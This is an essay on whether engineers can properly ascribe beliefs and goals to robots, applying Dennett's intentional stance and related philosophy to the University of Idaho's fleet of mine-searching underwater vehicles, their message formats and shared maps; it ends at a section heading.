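# Ascribing beliefs and goals to robots in multi-agent systems, and verifying what a robot believes

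## Beliefs, goals and the intentional stance

Engineers often describe robots in the terms people use for one another, saying that a robot wants to reach a waypoint, knows where its neighbours are, or believes that a door is shut. This is especially common when several robots work together, because each has to act on information the others have gathered. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such descriptions mean and when a machine warrants them. The answer matters in practice to engineers because a robot that acts on a wrong belief may fail to finish its job.

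Suppose several unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) are searching a stretch of seabed for mines. One approaches an object, slows down and turns away. An engineer following its track says it believes another vehicle has already inspected the object. The example is invented, but it fits the University of Idaho's fleet, whose vehicles send one another short messages about, for instance, which of them is inspecting a mine-like object. The engineer may mean her remark literally or as shorthand, but in either case a colleague could fairly ask how she knows.

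Horn, Hallin and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems*, define intentional states as states that refer to something outside themselves, such as goals, beliefs and desires. This sense of "intentional" is broader than the everyday one, since it covers a belief about the depth of the water as well as a plan. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, gloss the idea as "aboutness", which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks.

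Two odd features of aboutness matter when checking a belief. First, a belief can be about something that does not exist. A vehicle that mistakes a stray echo for a solid object would, if it has beliefs, have one about an object that isn't there. Second, the content of a belief depends on how its object is described. Someone may believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler, as Dennett and Haugeland point out. Similarly, a vehicle might believe that contact 14 needs no further inspection and have no belief about "the object nearest the harbour mouth", even though they are the same object. An engineer who ascribes a belief to a robot is therefore also choosing the words that give its content.

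*Agents as Intentional Systems*, part of a survey of agent theory, classifies beliefs as information attitudes, which concern what the world is like, and desires as pro-attitudes, which guide action. Goals are also pro-attitudes. A goal is a state of affairs that the system acts to bring about. According to the survey, an agent needs at least one attitude of each kind. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another.

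### Three ways to predict a vehicle

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) described three strategies that someone playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move. He called them stances.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the vehicle, this would mean working from the battery voltages, the current in every circuit, the thrust of the propeller and the drag of the water. This would work in principle, but nobody could complete the calculation for a working computer. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a vehicle with a flooded hull will sink whatever its program.

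From the design stance, one ignores physical detail and assumes the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An engineer who knows the vehicle's program might find a rule to skip every contact marked "done" and use it to predict the turn. Her prediction fails if a part malfunctions.

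The intentional stance makes a further, bolder assumption that the system is designed well enough to do whatever is rational given its goals and information. Its predictions can therefore fail because of bad design as well as malfunction. For example, a chess program with a blind spot can miss the best move even though no part of it is broken. The advantage of this stance is that the predictor doesn't need to know the system's circuits or code.

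Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure in order, and it is easy to run on the vehicle:

1. Decide to treat the vehicle as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. It has a sonar contact ahead, and it has received a message that another vehicle inspected an object at that position. So it ought to believe that there is an object ahead and that the inspection is over.
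3. Work out which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. It is there to get every object in the area inspected before its battery runs down.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. It will leave this object and make for the next one.

For step 2, Dennett's rule is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. This rule yields too many beliefs, because real systems forget and overlook things, and it yields no false ones. To ascribe a false belief, Dennett requires a special history of how it arose, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, the vehicle might wrongly believe that the fleet has dealt with contact 14 because it received a message that did report a finished inspection, but noise in the water had changed a 13 to a 14. Without such a history, the ascription starts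 to look like an excuse. The predictor likewise starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revises this assumption when the system behaves less rationally than predicted.

The intentional stance gives only coarse predictions. It doesn't predict whether the vehicle will turn to port or starboard, or how tightly. Dennett again compares this to chess, where a player may have dozens of legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. We usually can't use the stance to predict the exact move, but we can rule out most of the others.

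The engineer in the example ran the procedure backwards, inferring from the turn a belief that would explain it. This is riskier than it looks because, as Dennett noted in 1971, we can infer a belief from behaviour only if we assume a desire, and vice versa. If the vehicle's overriding goal were to keep away from live mines, the same turn would suggest that it believed the object was dangerous.

For Dennett, the choice of stance is practical, and one person may switch between stances without inconsistency. In his example of a chess computer, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance.

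### Whether the beliefs are real

If the choice of stance is practical, the beliefs may be only a manner of speaking. Dennett's 1971 definition of an intentional system left open whether such systems really have beliefs. He was happy to let people say "belief-analogues" if they preferred, since the predictions would be the same. For a while he called his view instrumentalism, the position that talk of beliefs is a tool for prediction rather than a description of anything. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, records that Dennett later thought the label "a tactical error" and described himself as having been a sort of realist all along.

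Dennett's 1981 claim is stronger. He holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. On this view, believing a particular thing is nothing more than being such a system and having that belief appear in the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour.

An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it would let us ascribe beliefs and desires to anything. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture hall as an example. We could say the lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. He replies that this description predicts nothing new, since we chose the belief and desire to fit what we already knew the lectern would do. With people, animals and some computers, the stance gives predictions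 that we can't in practice get any other way.

That reply invites another objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. What is available in practice depends on who is predicting. Martians who could compute the motion of every particle on Earth would not need the intentional stance to predict human behaviour, so it seems that to them humans would not be believers. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares, and still not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The same point applies to the vehicle on a smaller scale. It might have learned of the earlier inspection from a message or from its own sonar log, and it might turn left or right. In every case it leaves the object and goes on to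 the next, and "it believes the inspection is over" describes what these cases have in common.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say exactly what it is for such a pattern to be there. His test case is a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Suppose that the dots form alternating black and white bars, ten dots wide, with nine dots out of place. A sender can then transmit the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to name one position among 900, so the exceptions cost ninety bits and the whole message comes in far below 900. A pattern exists in some data, on this account, if there is a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list:

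$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{exceptions}) < L(\text{data})$$

Here L is length in bits. A pattern can exist even if no one has found the description. If noise changes so many dots that listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the description saves, no pattern remains.

He then moves to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule fixes the next state of every cell: if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it is on; otherwise it is off. The grid can in principle contain a general-purpose computer that runs a chess program. An observer using only the rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to learn the program's next move, but one who recognises the chess can ask what a good move would be and will usually be nearly right. The case is helpful for robots because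 it shows that an intentional description can be useful even to an observer who knows all the physics.

The compression test alone is easy to pass, since even a record of the lectern's position compresses very well. The test can show that a pattern is real, but not that it is a pattern of belief. To show that, Dennett still needs the earlier requirement that the intentional stance predict what other methods cannot predict in practice.

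The 1991 paper also raises a problem for verifying beliefs one at a time. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, somewhat differently. Both interpretations are compact and predict well over the long run, and both observers dismiss their wrong predictions as noise. They disagree about some cases, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation, rather than the other, a description of her real beliefs. But he allows that evidence can refute an interpretation outright, for instance when its defenders need increasingly far-fetched stories to save it.

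The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagrees with Dennett. He holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern seen in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. On this view, verifying a belief ultimately means finding it inside the believer. For Dennett, looking inside may explain why an interpretation works, but it does not by itself settle what the system believes. The dispute is hard to test with people, but robots have programs that someone can read, so Fodor's kind of check is at least possible for them.

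Dennett still considers a system's internal states relevant. A simple thermostat has a state that one might call a belief about the temperature of a room, but the same device, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett argues that as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer such substitutions are possible, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. A vehicle that combines sonar, position, messages and mission time is harder to reinterpret in this way than one with a single "skip" flag, which is close to the thermostat.

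### Legitimate ascription and useful ascription

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) separates the legitimacy of ascribing a belief to a machine from its usefulness, which Dennett's test combines. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone to understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or to repair or improve it.

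An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy ascribes beliefs even to thermostats, while granting that nobody needs to do so to study them. *Agents as Intentional Systems* quotes the computer scientist Shoham, who observes that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that someone wants it to. But this "does not buy us anything", because people already have a simpler mechanical account of the switch. Dennett would probably refuse to ascribe beliefs to the switch for the same reason as with the lectern, while McCarthy can accept the ascription and make no use of it.

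McCarthy gives several reasons why ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even to an engineer who has its complete program and could try to simulate it instead. She may be unable to observe the machine's current state, as is usual with an underwater vehicle. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the environment that nobody has. Beliefs can support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish. The ascribed beliefs may also be close to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find.

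His example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his job. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that the job has just run, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about how the system works internally.

### Three things that verification can mean

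The colleague who asks the engineer to verify her remark about the vehicle might want any of three things, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

One may doubt whether it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs to a robotic vehicle at all. This question of warrant concerns the whole system rather than a single turn it makes. To settle it, Dennett would compare how well the stances predict the vehicle's behaviour across many situations, McCarthy would ask what information the ascription conveys, and Fodor would want to examine the vehicle's internal structures.

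A colleague may also accept talk of the vehicle's beliefs but doubt that the engineer has identified the right one, which is a question of content. The vehicle may have turned because it believes that another vehicle has inspected the object, that the object is a rock, or that its own battery is too low for an inspection. To decide, the engineer needs evidence that distinguishes these possibilities, such as what the vehicle does next or what its memory contains. If Dennett is right about Brown and Jones, some cases may have no single right answer.

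Finally, he may want to know whether another vehicle really did inspect the object. This is the question of truth, and the evidence is on the seabed and in the other vehicles' records. McCarthy explicitly separates truth from content, saying that a good ascription matches our ideas of what the machine would believe, but the beliefs need not be true.

Truth does depend on content, however, because nobody can call a state mistaken before settling what it is about. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate this with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Its makers count it as in error when it accepts a slug. If the machine is moved to Panama, where a coin of the same size, weight and metal is legal tender, the same internal state counts as correct for the Panamanian coin and mistaken for the quarter, because the machine's owners now use it for a different purpose.

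Confusing a belief's content with its truth can lead someone to reject a correct ascription. If a diver finds that no vehicle ever came near the object, it does not follow that the engineer misread the vehicle. She may have ascribed exactly the right belief, and its falsity may explain why the vehicle swam away from a live mine. McCarthy describes a good deal of debugging in these terms. Someone diagnoses the fault as a false belief, then looks into the program only far enough to find how the machine represents that belief and what caused it.

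## How the University of Idaho's underwater vehicles share information

Each of the real Idaho vehicles stores a grid of numbers representing the search area, with no "contact 14", and messages from the other vehicles change those numbers. Anyone who claims that a vehicle believes there is a mine at a certain spot has to base that claim on the grid, so it matters what information goes into the grid and how late it arrives.

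Dean Edwards and his colleagues built the fleet with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. By 2009 they had five vehicles, including small submarines and two-tracked "crawlers" that drive along the bottom, according to SAE International's *Developing Fleets of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2009). The system is now old. In *UUV Magnetic and Electric Field Sensing Network II* (2022), Edwards and Canning report on a later Idaho project to measure magnetic and electric fields with a vehicle they assembled from sections made by the company Riptide. Other groups have continued to work on fleets. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Marine Robot Fleets to Advance Ocean Exploration* (2023) describes open-water trials in which software from Royal Holloway, University of London, directed a whole fleet and revised its plan during the mission.

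### The search and the roles

*Allocating AUVs for Mine Map Development in MCM* (Rajala and Edwards, 2006) describes how the fleet would search for mines. (MCM stands for mine countermeasures, and an AUV, or autonomous underwater vehicle, is another term for a UUV.) The US Navy wanted to cover areas as large as 30 km by 30 km in a week, which requires several vehicles. Seaweed, debris, a broken part or a device planted to defeat the search could prevent some of them from returning. If every vehicle kept its findings until the end of the mission, the findings of any lost vehicle would be lost too. Rajala and Edwards therefore gave every vehicle a map of the whole area, which the vehicles filled in during the search by sending one another short messages.

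The formation sweeps back and forth in parallel lanes. The leader makes the formation's decisions, the swimmers fill out the formation, and the followers replace lost vehicles and take a closer look at objects. (Other Idaho documents use "swimmer" for any of the submarines, as opposed to the crawlers.) A vehicle passing with side-scan sonar can detect only a "mine-like object", one regular enough in shape that it may be man-made, so a follower then inspects the object from several angles and classifies it as a mine or a rock.

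All the vehicles run the same program. Each has a permanent vehicle number and a formation ID that gives its current role. Because the formation ID can change, a follower can take over a missing vehicle's role, and any vehicle can become the leader.

The leader also decides which follower inspects which object. The obvious rule is to send the closest one, but in simulation this drew a follower into lanes that the formation had not yet reached and left it far behind. Rajala and Edwards compared it with a rule based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees between 0 and 1 instead of yes and no. For every pairing of a follower with an object, the leader computes three degrees. One falls as the follower's list of assigned objects grows (A), one rises with the object's distance behind the leader (B), and one measures how well the object fits the follower's lane (L). It then multiplies them:

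$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \mu_A \times \mu_B \times \mu_L$$

One low value can therefore keep a pairing from being chosen. The leader sends the order for the pairing with the highest product, or waits if every product is zero.

They scored both rules over 50 simulated runs by adding up how far the followers strayed from their places, with a heavy penalty for objects left unassigned. The average was 252,000 for the closest-follower rule and 182,000 for the fuzzy rule, about 28% lower. They had tuned the fuzzy rule to reduce this score, so the comparison probably favours it somewhat. The closest-follower rule also has the disadvantage of relying on each follower's last reported position, which may be out of date. The fuzzy rule needs only the positions of the objects and the leader, and the leader's record of its orders.

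### A slow channel

Radio barely penetrates water, so submerged vehicles exchange messages as sound. In *Support Platform and Communications to Manage Cooperative AUV Operations*, Cuff and Wall describe the acoustic modem the vehicles use, the WHOI (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution) Micro-Modem. Before each message, the sender's modem transmits a short packet that identifies the sender and the recipient, or marks the message as a broadcast. Each intended recipient that receives this packet switches to receiving mode. The sender's main controller then supplies the data, the modem transmits it, and each receiving vehicle passes it to its own controller. If nothing arrives in time, the receiver stops waiting.

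The same modem also works out the vehicle's position by timing pings between the vehicle and buoys at known places. *Decentralized Control of Multiple Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Edwards, 2006) raises the concern that a large fleet would flood the channel with these pings and other messages.

Rajala and Edwards simulated the modem with packets of 32 bytes, the smallest it then offered. Each packet took 3.2 seconds to transmit, or 80 bits a second, which is too slow for sending sonar data in bulk. Only one vehicle can transmit at a time, and each turn lasted five seconds because of the simulator's time step. Rajala and Edwards therefore had the vehicles transmit only critical information and infer the rest.

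### The six-slot message

A message in the 2006 language has six slots, and each slot accepts only entries from a fixed list. One of the examples that Rajala and Edwards give is a follower's report that it has found a mine:

| Slot | What it can hold | In this message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sender's vehicle number | 1 to 10 | 5 |
| 2. Sender's role | Leader, swimmer 1–10, follower 1–10, deactivated | Follower 1 |
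| 3. Message type | Request or information | Information |
| 4. Recipient's vehicle number | 0 to 10, where 0 means every vehicle | 0 |
| 5. Message | One of 6 requests or 7 items of information | "Object is a Mine" |
| 6. Additional information | A vehicle number or a map cell | Cell (175, 35) |

The printed example omits slot 3, but "Object is a Mine" is under information in the list of messages. The message means that vehicle 5, now serving as follower 1, is informing the whole formation that the object in cell (175, 35) is a mine.

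Two messages would normally precede this one. A swimmer broadcasts "Unknown Object" with the cell, and the leader then sends a follower the request "Inspect Unknown Object" with the same cell. There is no separate message for a finished inspection, because the verdict of mine or rock already shows that it is finished.

Rajala and Edwards designed the language to refer to objects by cell instead of by name, so that the vehicles would not all need to use the same names. If two objects lie in one cell, a vehicle can't indicate in a message which one it means. An engineer describing what a vehicle has learned from its neighbours therefore can't identify an object more precisely than by its cell. The engineer can report that the vehicle learned "the object in cell (175, 35) is a mine", but not "the cylinder beside the wreck is a mine", because no message could carry that detail.

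A vehicle with nothing else to transmit reports the cell it is in. The vehicles also have no message for "this cell is clear", so they infer which cells another vehicle has scanned from a series of its position reports.

### The 13-bit messages and the 32-byte reports

Horn and colleagues describe a leaner language, AUVish, with messages of only 13 bits. They credit it to Edwards, Rajala and O'Rourke (2007), *AUVish*, a paper for a 2006 conference, so it comes from much the same people and period as the six-slot language. An AUVish message identifies the sending vehicle, its role and its current task, such as swimming in formation or inspecting an object. A vehicle with more to report, such as an object's location, can use a short message to request permission to broadcast a 32-byte one.

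Simple arithmetic suggests how the two versions fit together. Thirteen bits can distinguish 2¹³ = 8,192 messages. The 2006 map can have 200 × 200 = 40,000 cells, so it takes 16 bits just to identify one of them. Coding each slot as compactly as possible, the full six-slot message would need:

$$4 + 5 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 16 = 33 \text{ bits}$$

That is far too long for a 13-bit message but fits easily in a 32-byte packet, which holds 256 bits. The sender's number (4 bits) and role (5 bits) would fit in the short message and leave 4 bits, enough for sixteen tasks. The actual layout may differ, but short messages probably handle the routine part of the older message, while anything that needs a location goes into a 32-byte report. The modem supports the short format, judging by the title of Edwards, Crosbie and colleagues (2010), *Synchronous Navigation of AUVs Using WHOI Micro-Modem 13-bit Communications*.

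### The map that each vehicle keeps

In the 2006 system, each vehicle's map holds one number per cell, and every cell starts at 0, for "un-scanned". A number between 0 and 1 means a vehicle has scanned the cell and found nothing, and the value shows how thorough the scan was. A 2 marks an unknown object, a 3 marks a non-lethal object such as a rock, and a 4 marks a lethal object. A 5 marks an area where a vehicle has disappeared, which the others should avoid.

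When the swimmer reports its unknown object, every vehicle that receives the message marks cell (175, 35) as a 2 on its map. The follower's verdict then changes the 2 to a 4. The map does not record which vehicle supplied the information or when, so a 4 from the vehicle's own inspection looks the same as a 4 from a neighbour's report.

The values between 0 and 1 come from a small calculation. Suppose there is a mine in the cell. If the first pass would detect it with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and the passes are independent, the chance that both miss is the product of the separate chances of missing. The map stores the chance that at least one of them detects it:

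$$c = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

For passes that detect with probability 0.7 and 0.6, this gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88.

The figure of 0.88 assumes that the two passes fail independently. But two passes with the same kind of sonar may well miss a mine for the same reason, such as silt covering it. In the worst case, the second pass misses every mine that the first one missed, so the true figure stays at 0.7 while the map shows 0.88.

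It is also easy to misread what the 0.88 is about. Rajala and Edwards call it the probability that the cell is cleared, but by their own derivation it is the chance of detecting a mine if there is one. How likely the cell is to be free of mines depends as well on how common mines are. If one cell in a hundred contains a mine, then after two passes that find nothing the chance of a mine in this cell is

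$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.12}{0.01 \times 0.12 + 0.99} \approx 0.0012$$

or about 1 in 800. If half the cells contain mines, the same two passes leave a chance of about 1 in 9. An engineer who reads 0.88 off the map and reports that the vehicle is 88% confident the cell is safe has therefore got the content wrong, even if talk of confidence is appropriate.

### How old the information is

The vehicles take turns transmitting, one every five seconds, so each vehicle in a fleet of five transmits every 25 seconds. Just after a vehicle transmits, the latest messages it has from the other four are 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds old. The numbering allows at most ten vehicles, and in a fleet of that size each transmits every 50 seconds.

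At 1.5 metres a second, a plausible speed, a vehicle covers about 37 metres in 25 seconds. Its last reported position can be more than 25 seconds old, because it reports its own cell only when it has nothing else to transmit. If it uses a turn to announce an object, the others may wait 50 seconds between position reports, while it travels 75 metres. The object's cell gives them only a clue to the vehicle's position.

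Orders queue in the same way. The leader can assign only one follower to one object per turn, so if swimmers find three objects at about the same time, the order to inspect the third comes at least 50 seconds after the order to inspect the first.

To fill the gaps between reported positions, a vehicle assumes that each of the others travelled in a straight line. This should work well for a vehicle keeping to its lane, but it will be much less accurate for a follower that is circling an object or cutting a corner to catch up.

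A vehicle's record of its own position isn't exact either. *Magnetic Signature Assessment System using Multiple Autonomous Underwater Vehicles (AUVs)* (Edwards, 2010) reports lake tests for the fleet's second mission, measuring the magnetic field of ships. With a new acoustic range every 30 seconds, one vehicle's onboard position estimate was off by an average of 1.84 metres when compared with a separate tracking system. This error is small compared with the distance a neighbour can travel between messages.

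### The leader's map against the true map

Rajala and Edwards used a mission simulator from the Naval Surface Warfare Center to test how accurate such a map is. The simulator treats each vehicle as a moving point with a sensor. They ran a formation through a field with mines, rocks and a device that could disable a vehicle. During the run, the leader built its map from the other vehicles' messages. Rajala and Edwards compared this map with a true one, drawn from the actual positions of the objects and paths of the vehicles.

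The leader recorded every mine and rock correctly. It also marked the dangerous area, but made it larger than necessary because it didn't know exactly where the lost vehicle had stopped. It marked everything between the vehicle's last known position and where the vehicle should have been when the leader concluded it was lost. The leader's map was least accurate in coverage. Its figures for how well the formation had scanned each cell were somewhat off, and its un-scanned cells didn't quite match the real ones, because of the straight-line assumption. Rajala and Edwards consider the map good enough to show which general areas need another search.

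This was a single run, and the researchers give no figure for how closely the two maps matched overall. More importantly, the simulation assumed that every message reached every vehicle without error. It also sorted objects into lethal and non-lethal automatically, so the correct labels are little evidence of how well a real follower would classify what it finds. The researchers computed the true coverage from a simplified sensor model, which they say is not the sensor's real probability function. The leader probably used the same model, in which case any error in it would affect both maps and wouldn't show up as a difference between them. The test does support the narrower claim that short messages are enough to build a roughly accurate map if they all arrive and the sensors behave as modelled.

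Gill, Arias and colleagues (2013) report in *Natural language-based correction method for autonomous underwater vehicle communications* that only 80–90% of underwater transmissions succeed. An object goes on the map as a mine only if the swimmer's report, the leader's order and the follower's verdict all get through. If failures are independent and no message is repeated, the chance that all three get through is between 0.8³ = 0.51 and 0.9³ = 0.73.

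A lost report can make another vehicle's map wrong, not just incomplete. The other vehicles infer which cells the swimmer has scanned from where it has been, and they treat a scanned cell as clear unless they receive a report of an object there. If a vehicle misses the "Unknown Object" report but receives the swimmer's positions before and after it, the vehicle will mark the cell as scanned with nothing found.

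Moving in formation is less vulnerable to lost messages. In the system that Edwards described in 2006, the leader periodically broadcasts its position, and every vehicle already has the waypoints for the mission. In simulations, the vehicles kept formation despite lost messages and the loss of any vehicle, including the leader. Cuff and Wall report a test of following in a lake. They recorded a vehicle's broadcasts of its position as it ran a course, then reprogrammed the same vehicle as a follower and played the recording back into the water. The vehicle followed a path offset from the recorded one, although no leader was there. The test shows that the broadcast alone can guide a follower, and that the follower had no independent way to check whether a leader existed.

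### Working out what another vehicle would transmit

Because every vehicle runs the same program, each one contains the rules the others use to act and choose messages. The Idaho researchers tried to use this in Language-Centered Intelligence (LCI). *Architecture and applications of language-centered intelligence for unmanned underwater vehicles* (Hallin, Taheri and colleagues, 2011) defines LCI as a second, parallel use of the fleet's existing language and logic, for anticipation and hypothetical reasoning. A vehicle can run its normal rules on a message that nobody has sent, or on a situation that has not arisen, and work out what would follow. Horn and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with a low battery that works through different ways to replace it. Their case that the vehicles have beliefs relies partly on this ability, so it matters how much of it the researchers had tested.

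Of LCI's three main modules, look-ahead inspection has the least evidence behind it. The 2011 paper presents it as part of the design, but the abstract gives no test result for it. *A MOOS module for autonomous underwater vehicle fleet control* (Tye, Kinney and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated mine search in which vehicles diverted to inspect objects, but a vehicle can do that on an order from the leader, without hypothetical reasoning.

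In *Enabling autonomous underwater vehicles to reason hypothetically*, Hallin, Egbo and colleagues (2009) planned a two-level approach to replacing lost vehicles, called imagination replacement. The vehicles would follow a standard procedure in normal circumstances and use hypothetical reasoning in extraordinary ones. The experiment addressed how to tell when circumstances are extraordinary. Its results were preliminary and did not cover whether hypothetical reasoning leads to better replacements.

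Message anticipation was developed furthest. Suppose the leader has sent a follower to cell (175, 35), and then receives a damaged message in which only the sender's number and the cell are legible. By running the follower's rules, the leader can narrow the message down to a few candidates: it probably says that the object is a mine, that it is a rock, or only that the follower is in that cell. The leader can't tell from the rules whether the object is a mine, because that depends on what the follower found. Anticipation can reconstruct only the part of a message that follows from information the vehicles already share.

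The module was still under development in 2011. Hallin, Horn and colleagues (2011), in *Message anticipation applied to collaborating unmanned underwater vehicles*, had analyzed error correction for AUVish-BBM, a later version of the language, to provide a basis for the module's logic. In 2013, Gill and colleagues added fuzzy logic and probability and reported that the method could repair most errors of one class.

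*Anticipation Strategies based on Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Communication* (Marulanda, 2013) gives the most detailed results, from tests of a related technique for the magnetic mission. Five simulated vehicles had to meet a moving ship at a set point, adjusting their speed according to the ship's messages about its progress. When a message was missing, a vehicle estimated it from the last two or five messages, which is closer to extrapolating a trend than to running another vehicle's rules. Marulanda tried four neural networks and one fuzzy-logic model on eight patterns of ship behaviour. In one case, the ship travelled at 0.8 of its proper speed and sent a message only every six time steps. The ship and the vehicles met 41.77 metres from the set point without anticipation, and 13.65 metres from it with one of the networks. Even when messages were scarcest, three of the five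 models reduced the error in every pattern, by more than 93% on average.

Marulanda also tested the fuzzy-logic model on two real wheeled robots, with three patterns of behaviour, and concluded that anticipation generally let the followers complete their missions. In the simulation, anticipation made little difference to the average error when the ship kept to its schedule, presumably because the vehicles' original plan was still correct.

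## The argument that the vehicles have beliefs

Horn and colleagues argue that the Idaho vehicles really have beliefs and goals, although less richly than people do. They are partly interpreting their own work, since the same five people wrote the 2011 paper (Hallin and colleagues) that set out language-centered intelligence (LCI), the fleet's planned capacity for hypothetical reasoning. Their chapter has one citation in Scopus, according to a university record, and the most relevant objections come from people writing about other systems.

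Their argument runs as follows:

1. It is legitimate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system if doing so helps to predict or explain what it does. This is Dennett's test.
2. The vehicles themselves take the intentional stance. Each one treats the others, and itself, as an agent that has beliefs and goals and acts on them.
3. People have to take the intentional stance toward the vehicles too. The physical stance needs calculations that nobody can carry out, and the design stance turns into the intentional stance.
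4. The vehicles therefore have beliefs and goals, in a reduced degree.

For anyone who accepts Dennett's test, the claim that people must treat the vehicles as believers would be enough to show that they have beliefs. A system can have beliefs without thinking about beliefs. Horn and colleagues say that a dog knows where it buried a bone and that bees tell one another where to find pollen, but that bees are almost certainly not aware of having beliefs. Still, it matters whether the vehicles treat one another as believers, because a vehicle that could think about what its neighbour believes would be a much more sophisticated believer than one that only stored facts about the seabed.

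### Whether the vehicles treat one another as believers

Horn and colleagues base their argument on the messages in AUVish, the fleet's short-message language. A vehicle chooses a message according to what it has encountered, the message is about that vehicle or its surroundings, and the vehicles that receive it change what they do. Horn and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully understand this exchange without referring to what the messages represent, and that it is therefore useful for one vehicle to take the intentional stance toward another.

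The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. In the older six-slot language, a swimmer can broadcast "Unknown Object" with a map cell, and a recipient needs a rule such as "on receiving this message, write a 2 in that cell". The rule depends on what the message is about, because a vehicle that wrote the 2 in the wrong cell would send a follower to the wrong place. But the rule refers only to the cell and the object, so a vehicle can use the message's content without representing the sender as believing anything.

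A better reason for thinking that the vehicles represent beliefs is that they make mistakes. Horn and colleagues argue that, since any vehicle can be wrong, a recipient has to distinguish the facts from what the sender believes. That distinction would be useful, but this doesn't show that the vehicles make it, and the 2006 map suggests that at least the earlier ones did not. Each cell of that map holds one number, with no record of which vehicle supplied it. Suppose vehicle 3 has inspected an object and marked it as a rock, and vehicle 5 reports that the same object is a mine. Vehicle 3 can leave the cell's value at 3, for a rock, or change it to 4, for a mine. It has nowhere to store "this is a rock, but vehicle 5 believes it is a mine".

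A vehicle can also guard against error without considering anyone's beliefs. Many communication systems attach a few check bits to each message, and the receiver discards any message whose check bits don't match its contents. The receiver might also keep a record of each sender's reliability, based on how often the sender turns out to be right, much as an engineer might keep a record of a faulty depth gauge.

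The most promising evidence is message anticipation, in which a vehicle works out what a missing or damaged message probably contained. Some methods clearly don't involve beliefs. Marulanda's neural networks estimated a missing message from the last few that had arrived, as one might estimate a missing temperature reading. LCI's method is more interesting, because the leader runs the follower's rules to find out what the follower would transmit. Whether this is evidence of beliefs depends on what information the leader applies the rules to.

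Suppose the leader has ordered vehicle 5 to inspect an object. Before vehicle 5 arrives, vehicle 7 passes close by, classifies the object as a rock and broadcasts the result. The leader receives the broadcast, but vehicle 5 is out of range, and the leader has enough information to work this out. Suppose also that a follower abandons an inspection as soon as its map shows that the object is a rock. If the leader runs the follower's rules on its own map, it will wrongly predict that vehicle 5 has turned back. To predict that vehicle 5 is still on its way, the leader must run the rules on a separate record of what vehicle 5 has been told.

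That separate record would count as a representation of vehicle 5's beliefs, or at least of something that functions like them. It would be about vehicle 5's information, it could differ from the leader's own, and the leader would use it to predict what vehicle 5 does. A leader without such a record only works out what it would transmit in vehicle 5's place. People often predict one another this way too, but they can correct for what the other person doesn't know. An experimenter could simulate this case and see which prediction the leader makes. Horn and colleagues report no such test, so replacing a lost message doesn't yet show that one vehicle represents another's beliefs.

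They make a similar argument about a vehicle's attitude to itself. A vehicle that reasons about a hypothetical situation must keep it separate from its actual one, or it would have no principled reason to act on one and not the other. They conclude that the vehicle distinguishes facts from its own beliefs. But a chess program searching ahead also keeps thousands of hypothetical positions separate from the one on the board. It needs no concept of its own beliefs to do this, only a way to label some of its data as suppositions.

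A vehicle could ascribe a belief to itself only if it represented its own information as possibly wrong. The coverage figures in the 2006 map do this to a small degree, because they describe the quality of the search as well as the seabed, but they give the vehicle only about as much self-knowledge as a measuring instrument has when its margin of error is printed on it.

Horn and colleagues finally appeal to the vehicles' "mutual interest" in one another's information. They rely on Dennett's remark that we can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward our fellows if we want to learn what they know. Dennett was discussing intelligent beings who observe, theorise and make bets with one another, so the remark applies to the vehicles only if they are already beings of that sort. A satellite-navigation receiver also needs information that only other devices have. It combines signals from several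 satellites, and some receivers can exclude a satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the rest, but nobody would conclude that the receiver wants to learn what the satellites know.

### Whether the design stance is unavailable

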